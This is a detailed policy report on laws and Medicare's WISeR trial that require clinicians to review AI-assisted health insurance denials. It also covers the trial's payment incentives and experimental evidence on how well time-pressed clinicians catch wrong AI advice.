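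A Pennsylvania bill, HB 1925, would stop AI from superseding a clinician's judgment, much as Georgia's law does. Legislators set it aside in May 2026 without rejecting it. Oklahoma's HB 3675 was still pending in July, and New Hampshire's HB 1406 had died. In North Carolina, a bill with a sole-basis rule interested Republican legislators in 2025. A Rhode Island bill that would have made regulators collect data on insurers' technology passed only one chamber that year, and its supporters planned to try again in 2026.

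States without a statute can still question insurers about their software. At least 25 have issued guidance based on a 2023 model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, KFF reports. The bulletin says that decisions made or supported by AI must comply with existing insurance law, and that regulators may ask insurers how a system was developed, tested and used. Regulators can use it to find a careless process, but the state's other laws determine whether a clinician has to sign a denial.

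### The case for these laws, and the insurers' case against them

Supporters usually reason that refusing care is a medical decision and that a doctor should answer for it. Tina Orwall, who sponsored the Washington law, said that only physicians should have the power to deny care because they have taken an oath to do no harm, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026). Her law also lets other licensed health professionals deny care. State medical associations backed the Washington and Texas laws, and the Iowa Medical Society made HF 2635 a top priority, as the River Cities' Reader (2026) reported.

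In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, 61% of doctors said they were concerned that insurers' use of AI was increasing prior authorization denials. This shows only what doctors fear, and they have a financial interest in fewer denials. But they see which of their patients were refused care and why, so their concern deserves some weight.

Insurers rarely defend letting software deny care. Cigna's chief executive, David Cordani, told a House committee in early 2026 that AI is "never used for a denial". If that is true across the industry, a rule against using AI as the sole basis for a denial changes almost nothing and places almost no burden on insurers. In *Ensuring Transparency in Prior Authorization Act signed into law*, Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Nebraska welcomed LB 77, which it had worked on with the state's hospital and medical associations. Its support suggests that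 the limit on AI was not a serious burden for the company, though not that the law is useless, since LB 77 also shortened waits and restricted how reviewers are paid.

The insurers' more substantial complaint is that state laws differ. A company that operates in ten states may need ten sets of disclosures and reports for one piece of software. Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans, which represents some nonprofit insurers, told KFF Health News that dealing with a patchwork of rules takes time away from getting patients the right care. AHIP, the main insurers' trade group, wants a single national approach. The objection is reasonable when applied to ten different reporting forms, but weaker when applied to requiring a doctor to read the file, because an insurer could do that the same way everywhere.

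Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state legislation he had seen would require a human to sign off on the AI's proposal without specifying what that means. Over time, he said, people tend to get a little lazy and approve whatever the computer suggests. His criticism fits Georgia's law well. It fits Washington's less well, because that law lists what the reviewer must consider, but it doesn't specify how thorough the review must be either.

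Many insurers also pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review prior authorization denials that involve clinical issues. The pledge could help people whom state laws don't reach, such as members of self-funded employer plans, if the companies running those plans apply it to them. But it covers only prior authorization, so using PxDx would not break it. "Medical professionals" is also broader than "physicians", and a quick signature would presumably count as a review. A state might treat a broken public pledge as a deceptive business practice, which every state's consumer law forbids, but that is an indirect way to enforce a review standard.

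### Can Washington, D.C. override the states?

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what he called excessive state regulation of AI. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and states that have such laws could lose some federal funding. The order makes exceptions for some laws, including those that protect children.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Carmel Shachar of Harvard Law School told KFF Health News that the power to override state law generally comes from Congress, and that a challenge to the order would very likely succeed. The National Health Law Program, which advocates for low-income patients, agrees that the order can't preempt state laws but worries that the threat of a lawsuit will lead states to enforce their rules less or write weaker ones. The order hasn't stopped states from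 legislating, and all seven states on RISE Health's 2026 list acted after it.

The order could not preempt state AI laws, but the White House has since asked Congress to do so. Its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence recommends a federal law that would preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws. The framework has no recommendations specific to health insurance. It would let states keep enforcing general consumer protection and fraud prevention laws, and a state could argue that its rule on denials is one of these.

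Congress has twice declined to bar states from regulating AI, including when a ten-year ban was proposed in the 2025 budget bill. It does not appear to have passed any such ban as of early December 2026, so the state laws remain in force. Any pending bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

If Congress preempts state AI laws, the damage to each state's rule would depend on its wording. Texas's ban and Nebraska's sole-basis rule regulate software directly and would be obvious targets. Arizona's HB 2175 would be much harder to attack as an AI law because it only governs how a medical director reviews a denial. Utah could lose its AI disclosure requirement but keep its requirement of independent medical judgment. A legislature worried about preemption therefore has a reason to regulate the reviewer rather than the software.

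## WISeR: Medicare's own trial of AI review

In traditional Medicare, the federal government pays for care directly instead of paying a private insurer to cover the patient. Since January 2026, technology companies have reviewed requests for certain procedures in this program for CMS, as part of a trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. CMS already required Medicare Advantage plans to have a clinician review medical denials, but for WISeR it had to write the terms for reviewers working on its behalf.

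Traditional Medicare had required prior authorization only for a short list of services, such as some outpatient procedures and repeated non-emergency ambulance rides. CMS (2025) announced WISeR in June 2025 as a way to protect patients and taxpayers from unnecessary care and fraud. The announcement came within days of the agency celebrating private insurers' pledge to reduce prior authorization (AcademyHealth and Yaver, *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, 2026).

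The trial covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is scheduled to run through 2031. CMS's notice, *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), lists 15 kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, neck fusion surgery, knee arthroscopy for arthritis, and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. In April 2026 CMS postponed two of the 15, deep brain stimulation and a spinal procedure, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

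Each state has one company. Sixty-six companies applied, according to records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Those chosen include Genzeon in New Jersey, Zyter in Arizona, Innovaccer in Ohio and Virtix Health in Washington.

### How a request works

A doctor who plans a steroid injection can send the request to the company directly or through the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the request should include diagnosis and procedure codes and, as needed, recent visit notes, test results, earlier treatments and the reasons the care is necessary. The company checks these against Medicare's coverage criteria, which WISeR doesn't change. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient.

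If the company refuses, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with one of the company's clinicians. But the right to appeal begins only when Medicare denies a claim, so the doctor must first warn the patient in writing that Medicare probably won't pay, and then provide the treatment. Few patients will have a spinal procedure on those terms, so formal appeals are likely to be rare. A Medicare Advantage member, by contrast, can appeal before having the treatment.

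The doctor can also treat the patient without asking for approval first. The company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it, and the doctor has 45 days to send the records. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that CMS's description of WISeR as "voluntary" applies only to the technology companies. Doctors in the six states can choose when the company reviews their work, but they can't avoid the review.

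### What CMS asks of the clinician

Software may approve a request by itself. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) requires a human clinician "with relevant clinical expertise" to review every refusal, and gives the example of a board-certified orthopedic surgeon reviewing resubmitted requests for knee arthroscopy. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* also requires the reviewer to be "appropriately licensed". These terms are close to the Medicare Advantage rule, which CMS cited in its notice as a guardrail on private plans' use of AI.

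The agency has been inconsistent about what the clinician does. In one published answer, it says technology can't "solely" carry out a refusal, which is a sole-basis rule. In another, it says any recommendation to refuse "will be made by an appropriately licensed human clinician, not a machine", which would bar software from even proposing a refusal.

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), which instructs the companies, is closer to the weaker version. Before refusing a request, a company must have a clinician or clinical reviewer conduct a medical review and "confirm" that the request fails Medicare's criteria. "Confirm" suggests that a person or program has already reached that conclusion. A separate sentence lets companies refuse requests that contain "technical errors" or are otherwise insufficient, without mentioning a clinician. CMS says elsewhere that every refusal gets a medical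 review, so this probably isn't an exception, but the guide should have made that clear.

The guide is also vague about what the clinician must look at. It requires the request to include all the documents needed to show that Medicare covers the care, and tells companies to apply the documentation requirements uniformly. It doesn't say that the clinician must open those documents instead of reading a program's summary of them. Its instructions for reviewing requests set no minimum review time or caseload limit. When a company reviews a bill after treatment, it must send the claims contractor a "medical review log" for audits, but the guide doesn't say whether the log must show how long the review took.

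The companies' agreements with CMS take precedence over the guide and could be stricter. However, CMS mentions no rule on time or caseload when it lists the model's safeguards, and it would likely have included one if it existed.

This omission is more telling than the similar gap in the rules for private insurers. CMS was choosing contractors, so it didn't have to persuade a legislature or impose new duties on an industry that might sue. It could have required a record of every page a reviewer opened, and with 66 applicants for six places, it could have let companies that objected withdraw.

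CMS relies instead on audits of whether decisions match Medicare's criteria. This is reasonable in principle, because a correct refusal does the patient no harm even if it took thirty seconds, and an auditor who rereads the file can catch a mistake that timing the review would not reveal. But the protection then depends on how many refusals CMS checks and what happens to a company that gets them wrong.

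### A quarter of the savings

The companies earn money from refusals and nothing from approvals. Following the steps in the guide, the payment for one refusal is roughly:

payment = average Medicare spending on the service in the area × (1 − earlier denial rate) × 25% × quality multiplier

The earlier denial rate is the share of claims for that service that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. The payment excludes those savings because they didn't result from WISeR. If a procedure usually costs Medicare $4,000 and the earlier rate was 10%, a company with a full quality score would receive $900 for refusing it.

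The American Hospital Association called this a "perverse incentive" in a letter quoted by HFMA, which covers health care finance. The letter gave the companies' share as 10% to 20%, below the rate now in the guide. A representative of Humata, another of the six companies, told HFMA that the companies "didn’t have any say" in the payment model. The contractors that normally review Medicare claims have no such stake, because CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews.

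CMS limits the incentive to deny requests in several ways. A company gets nothing for a denied request that it approves after a resubmission within 120 days, and it loses the payment if an appeal succeeds. It can earn only one payment per patient for a given service, and it bears the cost of every resubmission. CMS can also cut a company's payments for inaccurate or late decisions, or remove it from the trial.

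Most of these safeguards work only if a doctor or patient challenges the refusal. A wrongful refusal that nobody challenges earns the company the same $900 as a correct one. The quality score is supposed to deal with this, but EFF found in CMS's data reporting guide that a low score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%. A company paid the full rate for 900 correct refusals would earn more by adding wrongful ones, even if that cut all its payments by 10%, as long as more than 100 of the wrongful ones went unchallenged. Removal from the trial would be a much stronger deterrent if the companies believed CMS would do it.

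The payment method also gives companies a reason to keep reviews short. They pay for the clinician's time, and if a careful reading finds a reason to approve the request, they earn nothing instead of a possible $900. A hurried reviewer can agree with the software's recommendation to deny, which is the outcome the company is paid for. Nobody has shown that a WISeR company has told its clinicians to hurry or to refuse more requests.

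CMS told companies to exempt doctors from the process if they make at least ten requests in an assessment period and have 90% of them approved, with the first exemptions due in July 2026. A company earns nothing from an exempt doctor's requests, so it has some reason to keep doctors just below 90%, though such doctors would give it few requests to refuse anyway.

### The first months

The best evidence on WISeR's early performance comes from records EFF obtained, which Cohen describes in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (2026). Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved.

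A high refusal rate doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong. CMS chose these services because it thought doctors overused them, and doctors new to the process probably left out documents. But the volume gives some idea of the reviewers' workload, since 20,000 refusals over about 60 working days is roughly 330 a day. At the four minutes that Cigna allotted to a prior authorization, the two companies would have needed about three full-time clinicians between them, and at twenty minutes, 14. CMS could therefore get some idea of how long each review took by asking how many clinicians the companies had.

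Delays are better documented. One request went unanswered for 83 days. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson reports an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals in which approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals used to complete in about two weeks. Hanson also describes the letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies.

| Company | Date in 2026 | CMS's complaint | Company's response |
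|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 6 February | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility"; said it had fixed most causes |
| Innovaccer (Ohio) | 20 February | Online portal still closed after an extended deadline | None in the released records |
| Zyter (Arizona) | 27 February | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start |
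| Virtix (Washington) | 17 March | Blank or incomplete letters; "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the released records |

Zyter said that its problems did not affect clinical review. That may be true, since a computer fault can delay a letter even when a clinician has decided the case carefully. Virtix's blank letters are more worrying, because a letter has to explain a refusal in detail, and a doctor can't correct a mistake without knowing what it was. But a software fault could have produced the blank letters too. Of these complaints, only the one about Virtix's pattern of denials clearly concerns the decisions themselves.

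Innovaccer had warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. It planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready, which the clinician rule allowed because it requires human review only for refusals. Even so, doctors in Ohio complained in March about long waits. One reported patients "crying in pain" while their procedures were on hold, and another had waited more than six weeks for the tracking number that goes on the bill. Medicare's claims system generates those numbers, so Innovaccer may not have been solely to blame.

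Patients whose treatment is approved can still face delays and extra travel. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours each quarter for an injection in his spine. In February he made the trip only to learn that he now needed approval. He got the injection about a month later, having driven ten hours in total.

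CMS doesn't appear to have published how often doctors resubmit refused requests, how often the companies then reverse the refusal, or how many denied claims people appeal. It told applicants that it would require data on resubmissions and reversals. Under the payment rules, the deadline to resubmit requests refused in the first quarter was 28 July, so CMS should by now be able to calculate a reversal rate for that quarter. In June, Democrats in Congress wrote to CMS asking for more data, according to *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026).

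### Does the review reduce waste?

CMS argues that unnecessary procedures cost money and can hurt patients through pain, bleeding or infection. It cites an estimate that waste makes up 25% of American health spending. For traditional Medicare, it gives a narrower figure of $1.9 billion to $5.8 billion spent on low-value services in 2022, not counting fraud. Medicare as a whole was then spending close to $1 trillion a year. The trial excludes emergency care and services that patients can receive only as hospital inpatients.

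The agency's best evidence comes from its earlier prior authorization programmes. Medicare spending on a group of outpatient services, including eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections, fell by almost a third, from $51 million in the last six months of 2019 to $35 million in the same months of 2023. An evaluation of prior authorization for repeated ambulance rides found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. These results make it plausible that WISeR will save money without hurting many patients. But Medicare's usual contractors made those earlier decisions and received no share of the savings, so the results don't show whether a company that earns money from refusals will refuse the right requests.

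There is even less evidence on AI. CMS cites a Massachusetts insurer whose automated tool could process 88% of requests for hip and knee procedures in real time. This is a good reason to use software for approvals, but it provides little evidence of how well a clinician checks the requests the software doesn't approve.

Mistakes could also do more harm if CMS expands the trial. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists possible additions that need more urgent decisions, including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances.

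### The lawsuit over records

In its *FOIA Request* (2026), sent on 29 January under the Freedom of Information Act, EFF asked CMS for the companies' contracts and any tests of their technology for accuracy, bias and hallucinations (statements an AI system makes up). Healthcare Dive reported that CMS acknowledged the request in February but had released nothing when EFF sued on 25 March. EFF (2026) argued in its complaint that without these records, the public couldn't judge whether WISeR exposed patients to wrongful denials.

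The suit has worked reasonably well so far. EFF published about 1,000 pages of records on 8 September. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) reports that it published over 800 more on 27 October. The records include the companies' agreements, CMS's warning letters and the guide to quality scores. EFF says little is known about how the algorithms work or what data the companies trained them on. Its accounts of the records also don't mention how long clinicians spend on a refusal. CMS is still producing documents.

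### Attempts in Congress to stop it

In December 2025, four Democratic senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it, according to the Senate Finance Committee (2026). The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress, which can then cancel them. The health department replied that its notice was only guidance.

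GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), issued on 12 May, rejected that argument. Although CMS had stressed that WISeR doesn't change what Medicare covers, GAO concluded that the new process could affect whether Medicare pays a claim, and so substantially affected the rights of doctors and patients.

Democrats introduced resolutions to repeal WISeR in both chambers a week later, as Fierce Healthcare's *House and Senate Democrats move to overturn CMS’ WISeR* reported. In July the Senate voted 46–50, along party lines, against taking up its version. Some Republicans also opposed the trial. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or any similar programme in traditional Medicare. That bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left the trial running.

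WISeR was still operating in early December 2026. The temporary law expires on 11 December, and opponents will have another chance to cut off the trial's funding when Congress replaces it. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, but a bill to end the trial would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

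## Experiments on clinicians who check a machine's advice under time pressure

The Medicare Advantage rule, the state laws and the terms of WISeR all assume that a qualified clinician reviewing a proposed denial will notice if the software got it wrong. Researchers have tested similar assumptions on pathologists, radiologists and intensive care doctors, but apparently not on insurance reviewers. No one seems to have published an experiment in which clinicians reviewed prior authorization requests, some with a wrong recommendation attached, and researchers counted the errors they caught.

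Mello and colleagues write that evidence on how well AI tools work in insurance "remains scarce". According to Becker's Payer Issues' *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*, the same researchers would most like to know how long people spend on files they end up denying, which insurers have not shared. The experiments on other clinicians are indirect evidence because their participants were diagnosing or treating patients, mostly fictional ones, rather than deciding whether an insurer should pay.

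### Ten seconds per image

The experiment that most directly combines wrong advice with a time limit comes from pathology. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then again two weeks later with an AI program's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images. The estimates came from a real program that was highly accurate on about half the images and often badly wrong on the rest.

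The researchers measured automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. They counted a case when the expert's first estimate was on the correct side of the threshold, the program's was on the wrong side, and the expert then switched to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical studies. The countdown made no difference to the count, as 19 cases occurred with it and 19 without it.

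The errors in those cases were larger under the countdown, however. The experts missed the true figure by 28 percentage points on average, compared with 19 when they had no limit. With only 19 cases on each side and widely scattered errors, chance could easily explain that gap. There is better support for a related finding about how far the experts moved towards the program's estimate. The researchers measured this for each image as:

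reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

An expert who ignores the program scores 0, and one who adopts its estimate scores 1. Someone who first says 20%, sees the program's 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase. However, the program's advice didn't move hurried experts' estimates over the threshold more often.

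The program also reduced the experts' errors. Without it, they were off by 13.6 points on average, or 15.3 under the countdown. With it, they were off by 11.7, or 12.2 under the countdown. Rushed experts with the program therefore did slightly better than unrushed experts without it, and an insurer could fairly cite this result. But a coverage decision is usually a yes or a no, and the program looked worse by that measure. Experts who switched sides to agree with it corrected 29 wrong calls but changed 38 right calls to wrong ones.

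The 7% figure could understate or overstate how readily the experts accepted wrong advice. It is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the program was right, so the experts must have accepted a larger share of its wrong advice. But pathologists often disagree about these percentages, and no group repeated the task without the program, so some experts might have changed their minds after two weeks anyway. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) also caution in an earlier report on the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, that real deadlines come from the volume of work, not from a countdown on each image.

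Other research on time limits is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people depended more on automation when they were short of time and another in which they depended on it less. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a paper about college advisers, cites work by Snyder and colleagues in which people relied on algorithms when they had to decide quickly.

### Three, six or nine minutes

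Ten seconds is far less than the four minutes Cigna allotted to a prior authorization. In Australia, van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020) used limits closer to Cigna's in *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*. They had 85 final-year medical students, 16 physicians and 8 nurses answer 16 clinical questions from their own knowledge, then answer them again using a search engine for medical articles, with three, six or nine minutes to search. A search engine doesn't recommend an answer, so this experiment is mainly about the effect of time pressure rather than trust in a machine's advice.

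When participants felt they had more than enough time, they got 64.7% of the questions right with a search engine, up from 36.1% without it. When they felt they had too little time, they got 41.0% right with it, up from 30.7%. They were also more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one when they felt rushed.

These results compare answers by how rushed people said they felt, not by the time limit they had been given. Hard questions take longer and produce more mistakes, so some of the 24-point gap probably reflects the difficulty of the questions. Still, *The PERFORM Study*, which compared obstetrics and gynaecology residents with language models, also reports lower accuracy under time pressure. The residents, who had no machine's advice to mislead them, answered 73.2% of questions correctly without time constraints and 49.6% with them.

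### Wrong advice with time to spare

A randomized trial from the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave doctors much more time. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients, or about twelve minutes per patient. All of them had completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating a language model's output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, but for half of the physicians the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

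The physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). They also named the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5%. Only half of their cases contained an error, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the gap in correct first diagnoses on the flawed cases was about 29 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the physicians may never have seen the wrong advice.

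The trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none, because every physician in it could use ChatGPT. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that also measured their accuracy without advice. Correct advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they had been with none.

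*Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did even worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale and saw ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced ones. A law that requires expertise in the right field would probably reduce such errors, but many would remain.

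### Doctors who caught the errors

Two studies of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are more encouraging. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart. Each physician chose drug and fluid doses for six patients, and the supposed AI system recommended a dangerous dose for two of them. The physicians had no time limit, though the researchers planned for about seven minutes per patient.

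The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval, 75% to 91%), or 92% counting cases in which they asked for a second opinion. They also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, so some of their success came from general caution, but they clearly distinguished good advice from bad.

The physicians had two advantages that an insurance reviewer may lack. The unsafe doses were extreme, whereas a wrong denial can look exactly like a right one. The physicians had also examined the patient and chosen a dose before they saw the AI's recommendation. Eye-tracking data from 19 of them showed that after an unsafe recommendation they looked longer at the AI screen, but didn't look back at the chart or the monitor any more than after a safe one. This suggests they rejected the advice because it conflicted with what they already knew about the patient. A medical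 director who starts with the recommendation has nothing to compare it with until someone opens the patient's record.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger study. In late 2025, 228 American critical care physicians chose treatments for up to six complicated cases, and a panel of five experts had rated every option in advance. Physicians who received a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one 56.3% of the time, but would have done so only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the advice. Physicians working unaided chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. The study shows that doctors can do much better than the software advising them. It doesn't establish that imperfect advice helps, because the difference between the advised and unaided physicians was not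 statistically significant.

Physicians did this partly by adjusting the advice. The options formed a grid of fluids and blood pressure drugs, and when the recommendation was poor, physicians tended to pick a better option next to it. A reviewer at an insurer has less scope to adjust a recommendation, but can approve ten days of care instead of twenty. A few physicians wrote that the advice made them think harder, and one "felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Even so, physicians chose the software's exact recommendation 26.8% of the time, against 8.0% for unaided colleagues, and poor recommendations influenced them about as much as good ones.

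The median decision took 106 seconds, less than half of Cigna's four minutes. But the physicians worked at their own pace, and the researchers had already summarized each patient's case in a short description. A reviewer with a 40-page record would first have to find the relevant facts, or rely on a nurse or a program to find them. If insurers cited the result as evidence that a short review can be a good one, these differences would weaken their argument.

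Sivaraman and colleagues also checked the software against the records of 6,928 past patients. Its recommendations looked better than the original doctors' decisions overall, but not in two groups of complicated cases. If software approves an insurer's easy requests, clinicians may be left with the files on which its advice is least reliable, and its accuracy across all requests would be a poor guide to its accuracy on those files.

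### Three causes of a missed error

These experiments point to different reasons why a clinician might miss an error. Suppose a program recommends refusing a heart scan because it found no symptoms in the notes, but the patient has chest pain during exercise. A physician at the insurer could sign the wrong denial in any of these ways:

- **Too little time.** The chest pain is on page five, and the physician stops at page two to keep up with the queue.
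- **Trust in the advice.** The physician reads page five but assumes that the program took the chest pain into account.
- **Missing information.** The treating doctor's office never sent page five.

Ten more minutes would directly help only the physician who ran out of time. The doctors in Pakistan had about twelve minutes per patient and still followed wrong advice. A physician whose file is missing a page would benefit from extra time only by using it to call the treating doctor.

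The causes overlap. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check. A physician who could find page five in seconds might trust the program less, and one with a spare half hour might look for it. Giving reviewers more time could therefore weaken the effect of trust, but none of these experiments measured by how much.

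Missing information is the cause of error that researchers have come closest to studying in prior authorization, though they tested software, not reviewers. *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction* examined a language model's recommendations about reconstructive surgery for patients with head and neck tumours. The model recommended one type of tissue transplant far more often when the request included details of the tumour and the surgeon's reasons for preferring that operation. A physician given the same incomplete request might well have refused it too, and taking longer to read it wouldn't have helped.

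A rule that tells the reviewer to consider the whole record is meant to prevent excessive trust in the algorithm as well as hasty review. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) is sceptical of such rules. It argues that policies on human oversight condemn rubber-stamping without providing a standard for meaningful review, and that letting people override an algorithm, or explaining it to them, mostly hasn't improved their decisions. The sepsis results are a partial counterexample, since those physicians made better decisions by overriding bad advice. But they were specialists making the kind of decision they make at work, and they weren't being paid to agree with the advice.

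### How an insurer's review differs

The experiments were short, and the advice was wrong much more often than an insurer would presumably tolerate.

| Setting | Cases per person | Time per case | Share of advice that was wrong or poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 20 images, judged twice | Ten seconds or no limit | About half inaccurate |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 6 | About twelve minutes | Half, in the group with planted errors |
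| Festor and colleagues | 6 | No limit; about seven minutes planned | One third |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | 4 to 6 | No limit reported; median 106 seconds | About two thirds, for the single recommendation |
| Cigna prior authorizations | 120 a day for a score of 100% | Four minutes | Unknown |

If a program were wrong in 5% of the denials it proposed, a medical director reviewing 120 of them would see six wrong denials and 114 right ones. A long run of correct recommendations gives people a good reason to stop checking, and ten correct recommendations were enough for the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment. An insurer's reviewers would probably see fewer errors than the participants in these experiments, but they might miss a larger share.

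Repetition could also help, because someone who works with the same program for a year may learn where it tends to fail. In the pathology experiment, experts with more years in the field relied on the program less. Insurance reviewers can also check a request against written criteria, which makes many of their decisions simpler than choosing a dose for a patient with sepsis.

Participants in the experiments had no employer's targets to meet. They faced no penalty for spending ten minutes on a case, which would have lowered a Cigna doctor's productivity score. They also had no particular reason to prefer agreeing with the machine. The pathologists had to enter a percentage whether or not they accepted the program's, but an insurer's reviewer may be able to agree by pasting in a prepared denial.

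The prepared text creates another problem because a drafted denial letter is a language model's explanation, and the reviewer sees it first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which people deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view. The effect appeared in both physicians and laypeople, and was particularly strong among physicians when a language model's explanation came first.

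A medical director also has a narrower job than most of the doctors in these studies, who made the treatment decision themselves. People may do worse when they only monitor an algorithm. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

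Finally, an insurance reviewer may rarely learn that a denial was wrong, since most patients don't appeal. But feedback alone may not be enough. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) reports two experiments in which doctors trusted an AI system's classification of patients over their own evidence, including one in which the treatment had no effect. The software may not improve either. Mello and colleagues warn that some models learn from the outputs their users accept, so a wrong denial signed by a hurried doctor could lead the program to recommend more like it.

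## Rules that would reach the quality of the review

A regulator can easily check whether a licensed clinician signed a denial, but the signature is poor evidence of how carefully the clinician read the file. Legislators could also regulate the reviewer's workload, pay and records, check the results, or restrict the software. Each of these ideas has a precedent or a published proposal, but an insurer could comply with almost any one of them alone without reviewing denials more carefully.

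### A legal speed limit

Federal rules already limit how fast cytotechnologists, who examine slides of cells for signs of cancer, can work. Each may read at most 100 slides in eight hours, according to the review article *Informatics applied to cytology*. That is an average of 4.8 minutes per slide, slightly more than Cigna allotted for a prior authorization. Cytotechnologists must also record how many slides they read each day and how many hours they spent.

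The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) sets a stricter maximum of 80 gynecologic slides in a workday of at least eight hours, or six minutes each. Breaks and other duties don't count as reading time, so someone who reads for four hours may examine only 40. The maximum covers a person's work at all laboratories combined, and each laboratory must reassess its readers' individual limits at least every six months, based on their accuracy. In August 2026 the state proposed raising the maximum to 100.

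A similar rule could limit an insurer's medical director to 80 denials in eight hours of reviewing. A daily cap avoids a common and good objection to setting a minimum review time for every file, which is that simple cases need little time. The director could still reject an accidental duplicate in thirty seconds and spend twenty minutes on a cancer patient's claim. The cap would need to be checked against computer logs, because an insurer could report eight hours of reviewing for a doctor who signed all 80 denials in ten minutes.

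Small differences in speed can affect how much a reviewer misses. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts*, a paper on medical image decisions, cites research by Elsheikh and colleagues on cytotechnologists whose time per slide fell from 5 minutes to 3.7. The share of slides on which they found abnormalities fell from 10.4% to 8.3%, and their false negatives rose from 3.8% to 7.0%. Finding a few abnormal cells on a slide is a bit like finding one line in a long medical record, though a record could need quite a different amount of time.

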